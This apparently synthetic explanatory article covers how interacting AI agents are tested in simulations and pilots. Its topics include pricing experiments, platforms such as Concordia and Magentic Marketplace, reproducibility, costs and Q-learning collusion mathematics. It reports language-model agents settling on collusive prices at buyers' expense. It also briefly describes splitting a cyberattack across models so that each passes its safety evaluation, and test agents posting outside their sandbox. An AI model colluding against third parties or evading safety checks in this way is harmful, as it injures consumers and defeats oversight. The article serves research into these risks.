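# Simulations and pilot studies of interacting AI agents before full deployment

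## Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal. In most current agents, a language model makes the decisions and uses tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Others follow a policy, a rule for acting that they learned by trial and reward, a process called reinforcement learning. When agents bargain, trade or share work with one another, the result depends on all of them together. Researchers study such groups before general release mainly through simulations and pilots. A multi-agent simulation is an artificial environment in which several agents interact, and it is meant to have no effect on anything outside it. A pilot is a trial of limited size, time or stakes in which agents act for real people or handle real goods, money or systems.

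A pricing experiment shows what tests of single agents can miss. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for firms. They first tested each model as the only seller in a market. In all three runs of 300 rounds, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 settled close to the most profitable price, and it captured 99% of the highest possible profit in nearly all of the last 200 rounds. Agents running on four other models failed this test. The researchers then had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not message each other, and the researchers asked them to pursue long-run profit without suggesting collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level, at the buyers' expense.

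GPT-4 dates from 2023, so Fish and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 if a single owner had set both firms' prices. The agents were doing what their owners had asked, and a test with one seller could not have exposed the problem, because a lone seller has no rival.

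*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not "compositional", meaning that two agents can each be safe on every input when run alone but form an unsafe system together. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are among agents that anyone would build. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person can split a cyberattack into steps that look harmless individually and give them to different models, each of which has passed its own safety evaluation.

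Some dangers show up when an agent runs alone. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates the risks that come from one agent and its tools, memory and surroundings from those that come from communication, imitation and coordination among several agents. Deleting the wrong files is a risk of the first kind, and testing the agent alone can catch it. For the second kind, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in the configuration that will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds, because these failures often need time to appear and spread. A list of questions and answers will generally miss them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, the spread of one agent's error through a whole system and the leaking of private information between agents among the hazards that single-agent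 evaluations cannot predict.

### Who acts for whom, and where

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, such as each of the two firms in the pricing experiment. In *The Agentic Economy* (May 2025), Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues expect consumers to have assistant agents, which know their preferences, and businesses to have service agents, which respond on the business's behalf. At the time, few public agents were built to deal with each other. Shop chatbots served human customers, and assistants booked tables by clicking through websites made for people. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that developers built and tested their systems in isolation.

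*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two holidaymakers who want the same accommodation for the same date. Their assistants negotiate with a third agent, which handles the booking, and the assistant that gives way receives compensation it can spend on its user's other requests. This example becomes a scenario, meaning one specified setting of a simulation, once someone writes down the bargaining rules, each traveller's budget and wishes, and which three agents take part. The simulation involves no real rooms or travel. A hotel could turn the scenario into a pilot by letting fifty volunteers' agents bargain for real rooms for a month under a spending cap. Deployment is general use without a pilot's limits, when any guest may send any agent.

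### How sound choices add up to a bad result

The market that Fish and colleagues simulated is simple enough to work out by hand. It offers about 100 possible sales in each round, and every buyer chooses firm A, firm B or neither. Firm A sells 100 × x / (x + y + 1) units, where x is e raised to the power 4 × (2 − A's price) and y is the same expression with B's price. A unit costs 1 to make. If both firms charge 1.47, x and y are each about 8.3, each firm sells about 47 units, and each earns 0.47 × 47, or about 22. The same arithmetic for the competitive price of 1.47 and the joint monopoly price of 1.92 fills in this table of profits per round:

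| | Firm B charges 1.47 | Firm B charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A charges 1.47** | A earns 22, B earns 22 | A earns 37, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A charges 1.92** | A earns 12, B earns 37 | A earns 34, B earns 34 |

If firm B charges 1.47, firm A earns 22 by matching that price and only 12 by charging more. If B charges 1.92, A earns 34 by matching and 37 by undercutting. A earns more by charging the low price in either case, and the same holds for B. Both firms charging the low price is therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. Yet both firms would earn more if both charged 1.92. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which selfish incentives lead participants away from what would be best for them as a group.

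When the game is repeated, a firm that undercuts its rival gains 3 in the current round (37 instead of 34) but loses 12 in every later round (22 instead of 34) if the rival responds with low prices. High prices can therefore also be an equilibrium if the firms care enough about later rounds and see no fixed end to the game. Theory allows both high and low prices, so one has to run the agents to find out which they reach.

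High prices solve the dilemma for the two firms but harm buyers, so whether they are a bad result depends on whose interests count. Total sales fall from about 94 units to about 73, and those who still buy pay 0.45 more per unit, or about 33 more in all, while the firms together gain less than 25. Welfare, the total benefit to participants by a stated measure, therefore falls once the measure includes the buyers, even though no agent has malfunctioned. Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues make the more general point that capable and aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together, even when their objectives are very similar. Alignment here means that a system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal.

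### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by two things: what the agents want, and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Although both copies had the goal of clearing the road, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters built the clash into the training, so these figures don't estimate accidents on real roads. The experiment does show that two conventions can fail in combination even when each works among drivers who follow it.

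In a conflict, the agents' goals differ but overlap, and the outcome could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech, covering the depletion of a shared fishing ground as well as wars and lawsuits. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulated games in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Among the 15 models its designers evaluated in 2024, even the most advanced sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Newer models have long since replaced those, but the mechanism is older than any of them. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more themselves.

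Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually secret and at a third party's expense. In 2017, many German petrol stations began adopting algorithms that adjust prices in response to competitors, weather and past sales. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in places with two competing stations. The evidence for collusion is indirect, because strategies were inferred from margins, but it comes from a real market.

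The payoff table contains two of these failures, conflict and collusion. If only the firms' interests count, a pair of low prices is a conflict, because both firms could do better. A pair of high prices is collusion once the buyers' interests count too. A tester has to decide beforehand whose interests the test will measure, or a run that ends in high prices may be mistaken for successful cooperation.

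Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' incentives. More capable agents may act on those incentives more effectively and make the outcome worse.

### Degrees of contact with the human economy

Simulations, pilots and deployments differ most in how much the agents' actions can affect other people. Tomašev and colleagues offer terms for describing this difference. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which agents transact, and they classify these economies by origin and boundary. The origin is intentional if someone builds the economy for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if the economy grows out of many separate decisions to adopt agents. The boundary may be permeable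 or impermeable, depending on how much events inside and outside the economy can influence each other.

A simulation is intentional and as close to impermeable as its builders can make it. A pilot is also intentional, but its organisers open the boundary by a measured amount, so the fifty hotel guests sleep in real rooms and pay real money, up to the cap. Deployment is highly permeable, and no single party designs it. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead by default to a vast, highly permeable agent economy that emerges without being designed, which in practice would mean agents taking part in the human economy. They cite as a warning the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many researchers attribute to trading algorithms reacting to one another. In a permeable agent economy, a similar collapse could spread to people who had never used an agent. Tomašev and colleagues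 suggest that agents may first need testing in an impermeable sandbox before they are used in higher-risk sectors.

However, Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent economy may only ever be partly sealed, and that a fully sealed one would be useless, since its purpose is to supply people with goods and services. A sealed test environment can still be useful, because its purpose is to produce knowledge, but its seal may also be only partial. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made some 18,000 posts on a German message board, which they were using to communicate during a web-retrieval task.

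Sealing also has a drawback for the experimenter because, by definition, it works in both directions. It keeps harm in, but it also keeps out real-world influences such as new competitors, customers who complain, and strangers' agents that follow unfamiliar rules. A pilot lets in some of these influences but exposes someone to the results.

### Three claims that a test may support

Testing agents together can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an outcome can happen. One well-documented run is enough to show this, provided that neither a software fault nor a hidden instruction produced the result. Fish and colleagues phrase their main finding as a claim of this kind, writing that "there exist AI algorithms" that collude on their own and that firms could adopt without a long and costly training period. One solid case would disprove a regulator's assumption that such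 collusion is impossible.

To show that one design does better than another, an experimenter has to run both many times, hold everything else fixed and check that the difference exceeds chance. Fish and colleagues did this with two sets of instructions for pricing agents. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. When both firms in a market used the same instructions, the long-run profit version led to clearly higher prices and higher profits over 21 runs of each. But when the two versions met in one market, the firm whose agent had read about undercutting earned more. A ranking of designs may therefore reverse when the agents they interact with change.

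The hardest thing to estimate is how often a behaviour will occur in real use. Repeating a scenario a thousand times measures precisely how often the behaviour occurs in that scenario, but not how common the scenario is. An estimate for real markets would need to account for which models firms use, what instructions they write, how many of their rivals also use agents, and how often employees overrule the agent's price. That requires a representative sample of actual use, or a simulation checked against one. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for studies of how well multi-agent tests and simulations match real deployments. The German petrol data come closer to this standard than any of the laboratory results above, but they cover one product and the pricing software of 2017, so a frequency measured there may not apply to language models selling something else.

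## How a multi-agent simulation works, step by step

A multi-agent simulation repeats three steps: the environment shows each agent part of what has happened, the agents choose what to do, and the environment computes the consequences. Platforms implement these steps very differently, and the differences can change a result as much as changing the agents can. One formal model describes nearly all of these platforms and separates what the agents contribute from what the experimenter has built.

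### The formal model

Game theorists call this model a partially observable stochastic game. "Partially observable" means an agent may see only part of the situation, and "stochastic" means chance may affect what happens. The table lists the parts of the model, with examples from the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the pricing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| n | The number of agents | 2 |
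| s | The state: everything in the simulated world that can affect what happens next | All prices, sales and profits so far |
| oᵢ | The observation that agent i receives | Both firms' past prices, and firm i's own sales and profit |
| O(o given s) | The observation rule: the probability of each set of observations in state s | Both agents see all prices, but neither sees its rival's sales |
| aᵢ | The action that agent i chooses | Firm i's next price |
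| T(s′ given s, a) | The transition rule: the probability of each next state s′, given the current state and all the agents' actions together | The formula that turns two prices into sales and profits |
| Rᵢ(s, a) | The reward to agent i | Firm i's profit in that round |

A scenario also fixes the starting state and the number of rounds. Each agent brings a policy, written πᵢ(aᵢ given hᵢ), which is the probability that it takes each action given hᵢ, its own history of observations and actions. If the agents move at the same time, the probability that one round unfolds in a particular way is a product:

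O(o given s) × π₁(a₁ given h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ given hₙ) × T(s′ given s, a)

The probability of a whole run is the probability of the starting state multiplied by these products for every round. Experimenters usually want to learn about the π terms, which describe how the agents behave. But they write O and T themselves, and an error in either alters the probability of every outcome, just as a change in the agents would. A surprising result may therefore come from the agents, the environment or how the two interact.

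Reinforcement learning uses the reward R to shape an agent's policy during training, whereas a language-model agent usually has a goal written into its prompt, and the experimenter computes R afterwards as a score. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for building simulations with language models, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They point out that its agents are neither reinforcement learners nor rational utility maximisers. A low score from such an agent may mean only that the prompt described a different goal from the one the score measures.

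### From observation to action

Each cycle begins when the environment converts its state into a form an agent can process. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town built for 25 language-model agents. The software stores the town's places and objects as a tree and converts the tree into sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each agent learns only about things within a set distance, and its own map of the town goes out of date when it leaves an area.

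Converting a world into text loses information, and an observer can mistake the resulting errors for bad manners. Smallville's college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but some agents went in while it was occupied, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually serve several people at once. Others walked into shops after closing time. Park and colleagues thought that a fuller description, such as "one-person bathroom", would probably solve the problem.

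The agent also needs its past. A long run produces more text than a model can read at once or use well, so the software has to select from it. In Smallville, each stored memory earns a score with three parts, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1 and then adds together:

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory. It falls to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
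- Importance is the language model's own rating of the event from 1 to 10, where brushing one's teeth rates 1 and a break-up rates 10.
- Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation.

The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt. This selection can miss relevant memories. One agent, Tom, retrieved his plan to discuss an election at a Valentine's Day party but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party, so he was unsure whether there would be a party even though he was sure what he would discuss there. Agents also embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly said that a neighbour was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

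Prompt wording can also distort results. In the pricing experiment, a few sentences about undercutting were enough to lower prices. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend varying the phrasing of questions and the incidental details of a scenario to check that irrelevant changes don't affect the results.

The designer also chooses what form an agent's answers can take. In Concordia, an answer can be free text, a number or a choice from a list. The simulation in *Doing Things with Words* (2025) used multiple-choice questions, which make actions easy to count and compare but prevent agents from doing anything the designer didn't list.

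### Whose action takes effect first

After agents choose their actions, a scheduler determines when those actions take effect. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements that Concordia now supports. In a simultaneous simulation, all agents act within the same time step, as when traders submit orders together. In a sequential simulation, agents take turns, which suits conversation. In an asynchronous simulation, agents can act at any time, like users of social media.

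Suppose two travellers' assistants want the last room in a hotel. If they take turns, the one that moves first gets the room. If they act simultaneously, both requests arrive together and the hotel needs a rule for breaking ties. In an asynchronous simulation, the assistant that replies faster gets the room. If the same assistant always moves first, its success is not evidence that it bargains well. The 2023 version of Concordia therefore draws the order of turns at random. It can also process several turns at once to save time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often produces inconsistencies. For example, both assistants could end up with the same room.

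Message delay is a particular problem in asynchronous runs. An agent's response time depends on the size of its model, the network and the load on the provider's servers. A seller on a slow server may lose to a seller with a worse offer, and a second run at a quieter hour may reverse the result. Experimenters can avoid this with a simulated clock. The software gives every message an arrival time and handles messages in that order, however long they took to produce.

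The length of a time step affects the result too. If each step lasts an hour, an agent cannot respond to something that happened a minute ago. Concordia can run part of a simulation on a second, faster clock. In an example from Vezhnevets and colleagues, life in a fishing village advances by the hour, while a separate process simulates the fishing in finer detail.

### Settling what happens

The simulation must then calculate the effects of the agents' actions. A rule engine does this with ordinary code, such as the formula that turned prices into sales. It applies the same rules every time, and anyone can inspect the code. However, it can handle only actions its programmers anticipated.

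Concordia can use a language model as referee instead. It calls the referee a game master, after the storyteller in games like Dungeons and Dragons. An agent writes what it is trying to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master then decides what actually happens, resolves clashes between agents' actions and tells each agent what it can observe. Vezhnevets and colleagues write the process as a chain of samples from a language model p:

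- Action: a ~ p(summary of the agent's memory and circumstances)
- Event: e ~ p(summary of the world, a)
- Observation: o ~ p(updated summary of the world)

The sign "~" means "is a random draw from". The second line serves as the formal model's transition rule T, and the third serves as its observation rule O. A language model therefore generates the laws of the simulated world, and these laws may change with the model's version or prompt.

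A referee of this kind can add facts that nothing supports. In an example event statement from Vezhnevets and colleagues, Alice goes to the grocery store and meets Bob in the cereal aisle. Unless the simulation's records place Bob in the store, the referee has invented the meeting, and both agents may remember it and act on it. The referee can also wrongly judge that an agent did not notice an event, in which case the agent receives no observation of it.

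Concordia's main safeguard is the grounded variable, a quantity such as money or votes that ordinary code tracks. This lets the game master refuse a payment that exceeds an agent's balance. Experimenters can also limit what the game master has to decide. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) divides its Concordia experiments into scenes, each with a fixed location, set characters and planned events. The agents may write what they like, but the game master has to keep the consequences within the experiment's procedure. *Doing Things with Words* adds a component that identifies which other agents an action affects, so the game master is less likely to overlook them.

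How much freedom a referee should have depends on the simulation's purpose. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) distinguish between users who want to compare AI systems fairly, those who want a good story and those who want to model real social processes. A referee set up for storytelling may favour a satisfying turn of events over applying the rules consistently, which is useful in a game but makes the run poor evidence about agents.

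### Keeping the log and the score

The software records each round and, during or after the run, computes a score from the record. Profit and completed purchases are easy to compute. Conduct in free text is harder to score, so experimenters often ask another language model to judge it, which introduces that model's errors.

Even an exact measure can give a high score to an unrealistic simulation. *LiveSim* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulated viewers of live video streams and checked each simulated action against what the real viewer had done. Among the eight unmodified models compared, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the second-highest rate of exact matches, at 54%, which it achieved by replacing varied reactions with generic comments. Its overall mix of actions was further from the real viewers' mix than that of any other model in the comparison.

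### The main designs

Platforms differ mainly in how much of the simulated world they define in code and how much they leave to a language model. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of small two-dimensional worlds made of squares, is at the code end of this range. At every step, each agent sees an image of the squares around it and chooses a simple action, such as moving or turning. The agents are policies trained by reinforcement learning, which takes a very large number of steps. This is practical because no step requires a call to a language model. However, the agents cannot discuss a deal in words unless a designer has built a form of communication into the world.

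ABIDES, a simulator of financial exchanges, also relies on code. It is built around an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The exchange matches the best prices first and, at equal prices, the earliest offers. ABIDES runs on a simulated clock, so the experimenter can control how long orders take to arrive. Suppose two traders with identical strategies notice the same underpriced share at the same time. If one trader's orders take 1 millisecond to arrive and the other's take 5, the first trader gets the share and the profit. If the experimenter swapped the delays, the second trader would get them instead.

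Social-network simulators add a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. In the formal model, the recommender is part of the observation rule, because an agent can respond to another's post only if the recommender shows it. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe OASIS, one such simulator, which supports up to one million agents. They built their own simulator on top of OASIS because it has no modular way to swap one platform policy for another.

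The simulator uses formulas for most behaviour. A simulated user skips a video if its opening is too weak. Otherwise, the software compares 50 numbers that represent the user's tastes with 50 that represent the video, then draws a viewing time and reactions such as a like or a comment. Language models are optional and handle tasks such as writing captions and planning a creator's campaign. Relying mostly on formulas keeps large runs affordable, but users cannot react to a video in ways the formulas leave out.

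Smallville relies far more on language models, although code still moves the characters around the map. Besides memories of events, its agents store reflections and plans. A reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens roughly two or three times per simulated day. The software gives the model the 100 latest records, asks what questions they could answer, retrieves memories relevant to those questions and stores the model's conclusions as new memories. To plan, the model outlines a day in five to eight parts, then divides them into hours and then into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. When the software skipped planning and asked only what an agent would do at the present moment, a student named Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

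Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a party but did not script the agents' joint activities. After two simulated days, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three mentioned conflicting commitments in later interviews, and the other four expressed interest but had made no plan to attend.

Concordia is a toolkit for building different simulated worlds. A designer assembles each agent from components, such as a memory, a set of beliefs or a planner, and exactly one component makes the final choice of action. An experimenter can therefore test whether an agent's planner caused a failure by replacing only the planner. The game master is also built from components, so the experimenter can use the same method to check directly whether a result depends on how the game master settles events.

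Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) runs customers' and businesses' agents as separate programs that reach a central market through web requests, much as software already connects to commercial platforms. Code handles the catalogue, messages and payments, while language models decide what to ask, offer and buy.

| Platform | Usual agents | World | What settles the outcome |
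|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Policies trained by reinforcement learning | Grid of squares | Code |
| ABIDES | Trading programs | Exchange with an order book | Code, on a simulated clock |
| OASIS | Language models | Social network with a recommender | Platform code |
| Smallville | Language models with memory, reflection and plans | Map of a small town | Code for movement, a language model for changes to objects |
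| Concordia | Language models assembled from components | Whatever the designer describes | A language-model referee, with code for chosen quantities |
| Magentic Marketplace | Language models running as separate programs | Market reached through web requests | Code |

### One purchase in Magentic Marketplace

Suppose a customer wants fish tacos and a horchata, a sweet rice drink, at a restaurant with live music. Together, the two items cost $15 on average. Bansal and colleagues set the value of a satisfied request at twice the average price, here $30, and count a request as satisfied only if the purchase meets every requirement. Restaurant A charges $14 but has no live music. Restaurant B charges $16 and Restaurant C charges $13, and both have live music. The prices and restaurants are invented, but the steps follow the platform's design.

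The market has three endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests from software. Every agent first uses "register" to submit its name and a description, and it gets back a token that identifies it. The "protocol" endpoint returns a list of the available actions and the format each one requires. Agents do everything else through "action". If the designers later add refunds or reviews, these will appear in the protocol list, and older agents will still work.

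The purchase itself uses five actions:

1. The customer's agent sends a search for tacos with live music. The market returns the names and descriptions of restaurants, but the agent doesn't yet know what each would charge.
2. It sends a text message to A, B and C, asking about prices and music.
3. The restaurants' agents use "receive" to collect the question. The customer's agent will use the same action to collect their answers.
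4. Each restaurant's agent sends an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. B's arrives first, A's second and C's last.
5. The customer's agent sends a payment that names the proposal it accepts, and the market returns a transaction number.

The score is the value of the request minus the price, with the value counted as zero if the purchase doesn't satisfy the request. Buying from C yields 30 − 13 = 17, and buying from B yields 30 − 16 = 14. Buying from A yields 0 − 14 = −14, because a meal without live music doesn't satisfy the request. Bansal and colleagues call the sum of these scores over all completed purchases "consumer welfare." It leaves out the restaurants' earnings, so it measures only how well customers fared.

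The customer's agent has to decide whether to pay B or wait for C. Bansal and colleagues found that the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so if replies had always come in the same order, the same restaurant would have kept winning sales. Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can make proposals. Businesses therefore cannot search for customers, so the simulation leaves out some real sales tactics.

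Bansal and colleagues generated all the customers and businesses artificially. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and no customer's order is contained in another's, so an offer tailored to one customer will not satisfy anyone else. The larger of their two markets has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

### What makes a run repeatable

A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. It can fix the order of turns, the message delays on a simulated clock and the invented customers. In a simulation made entirely of code, such as Melting Pot, a seed can be enough to reproduce a whole run. A language model accessed over the internet may produce different text from the same prompt even with random sampling turned off, because providers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change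 the choice of a word. That word enters the other agents' prompts, and the runs become increasingly different.

To test whether memory, reflection and planning each made Smallville's agents more believable, Park and colleagues took agents from the end of one run and interviewed them with some of these parts switched off. Because of the drift, rerunning the town without a part would have changed what happened to the agents, and their answers would no longer have been comparable. In rankings by 100 people, the complete design came first, and believability fell with each part removed. Park and colleagues think the true differences are probably larger, because every version drew on memories that the complete design had produced.

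The exact model version can matter more than any seed. Xu and colleagues measured how well simulated viewers reproduced real viewers' steps towards risky involvement with a streamer, such as sending private messages. In the same simulator, GPT-4o-mini scored 21 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 59 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A provider may also update or withdraw a model. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* avoided that risk by using Gemma 2, which anyone can download and keep. Researchers need to record the model's settings as well as its version. Bansal and colleagues note that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in their tests of longer search results.

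A complete log contains every prompt, reply, action and change of state, with its time and order. The simulator by Zhang and colleagues uses an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A log like this lets other researchers find the step at which a run went wrong, or score the run in a new way without repeating it. For example, someone who thinks the pricing experiment should count buyers' losses could calculate them from the recorded prices and sales. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement says that the code, data and experiment templates are public, so others can check the environment as well as the results.

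Since no run can be reproduced exactly, experimenters need several independent runs. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differ. Suppose five runs have an average welfare of 1,800 and a standard deviation of 100. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is 100 / √5, or about 45, and halving it would take four times as many runs. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 124 points either side of 1,800, so another design that averages 1,850 might be no better.

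Adding agents to one run does not replace repeating the simulation. In a simulated market with 100 customers, the customers affect one another through the businesses they share, and a chance event early on may influence them all. The run therefore provides only one observation for a question about the whole market.

### What a run costs

In the simplest design, each agent makes one call to a language model per turn. Xu and colleagues use a single call to produce both an agent's next action and its updated state of mind. A simulation with 100 agents and 50 turns needs 5,000 calls in this design.

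Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so this calculation assumes round figures of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If each call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 200, the run reads 15 million tokens for $30 and writes 1 million for $10. Other designs change the total considerably:

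| Design, with 100 agents and 50 turns | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost at the assumed prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn, with selected memories | 5,000 | 15 million | 1 million | $40 |
| The same, but the model writes 2,000 tokens per call, mostly reasoning | 5,000 | 15 million | 10 million | $130 |
| Ten calls per turn, for memory updates, a referee and observations | 50,000 | 150 million | 10 million | $400 |
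| One call per turn, but every agent reads everything that all agents have written | 5,000 | 2,465 million | 1 million | $4,940 |

The last design is so expensive because the shared record grows by 100 × 200 = 20,000 tokens per round. By the final round, each agent must read 980,000 tokens of history. Many providers discount text they have processed recently, which would reduce this bill. Selecting memories reduces it far more but risks omissions like Tom's.

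Costs also rise with the number of agents. At $40 for 5,000 calls, each call costs 0.8 cents, so a million agents acting once would cost $8,000. That explains why Zhang and colleagues leave most viewing decisions to formulas. In 2023, Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars and several days simulating 25 agents for two days of game time.

The scheduler determines much of the running time. If each call takes three seconds and agents take turns, 5,000 calls take a little over four hours. If all 100 agents act simultaneously and the provider accepts 100 requests at once, the same run takes two and a half minutes. A faster schedule may also change the results, so a fair comparison uses the same schedule throughout. Comparing two designs with five runs each takes ten runs, which cost $400 for the cheapest design in the table and $49,400 for the most expensive.

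## Simulations that test the predictions of a theory

Some simulations place agents in a game whose equilibrium economists have worked out. The experimenter runs the game many times and measures how far the results are from the prediction. The experimenter then changes one parameter, such as the number of firms, and checks whether the results change as the theory predicts. Agents may land near a predicted price by chance, but they are unlikely to keep matching the theory by chance through a series of changes.

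In the best-known test of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices and compete in a simulated market. Fish and colleagues later used the same market with language models, so the same benchmarks apply, apart from a change of scale. Each firm earns about 22 per round at the competitive price of 1.47 and about 34 at the joint monopoly price of 1.92.

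### The market and the profit index

The demand formula used earlier to work out the table of profits is a case of the logit model. In its general form, firm i's share of potential buyers is:

qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ) / μ) / [Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ) / μ) + exp(a₀ / μ)]

Here pᵢ is the firm's price, aᵢ is the quality of its product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. Calvano and colleagues set quality to 2, a₀ to 0 and μ to 0.25. With these values, a firm that undercuts its rival wins some but not all of the rival's customers. As μ approaches 0, the products become interchangeable, and the cheaper firm takes nearly the whole market.

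To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used an index of profit:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose a firm would earn 20 under competition and 30 if one owner controlled both firms, and it earns 28. The index is (28 − 20) / (30 − 20), or 0.8. A value of 0 means the firms earn no more than they would under competition, and 1 means that together they earn as much as a monopolist would.

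The index can make prices look closer to the monopoly level than they are, because profit changes little near its peak. If both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 32 and the index is about 0.87, although the price is only about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92.

### How the algorithms learn

The algorithms use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values. Each row is a state, which here means the two prices charged in the previous period. Each column is a price the firm could charge now. With 15 permitted prices, the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. After every period, the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

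new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate α is the weight given to new information. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit next period. The main experiment uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If a cell holds 500, the firm earns 34, and the best cell in the next row holds 600, the cell's new value is 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (34 + 0.95 × 600), or about 516. The estimate rises because the price led to a state that looks profitable.

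The algorithm also has to try prices that look bad, or it would never find the good ones among them. It picks a random price with probability exp(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the algorithm chooses at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

Calvano and colleagues gave the algorithms no information about demand and no way to exchange messages. The average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of α and β, and was 0.85 in the main experiment of 1,000 separate sessions.

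### What happens after a price cut

A high index alone doesn't prove collusion in the economist's sense, which requires firms to keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against a cut. The algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which algorithms that chose how much to produce restricted output most when they had no memory. An algorithm without memory can't retaliate, so the restriction probably came from poor learning.

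To tell the two explanations apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting firm's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

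After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next period before returning to the old level. If they had only been drifting back to that level, their prices would have started to rise at once. The further fall makes sense as a punishment, and the algorithm that had been forced to cut behaved as if it expected one, because it lowered its own price again.

Calvano and colleagues also checked whether each algorithm's final strategy was the best reply to the other's. Along the path that prices followed, both algorithms used best replies in about half of the sessions. In the rest, they usually lost very little by using a slightly worse strategy. The algorithms had therefore come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, though they seldom had the best reply to situations that rarely arose.

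### Changing one condition at a time

Theory gives a rough threshold for how patient firms must be to keep prices high. Suppose each firm responds to any undercutting by charging the competitive price for ever. Keeping to the monopoly price earns 34 in every period. The most profitable undercut, to about 1.65, earns 41 once and 22 in every later period. Staying with the high price pays if

34 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22 × δ / (1 − δ)

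which simplifies to δ ≥ (41 − 34) / (41 − 22), or about 0.37. Without rounding the profits, the threshold is about 0.39.

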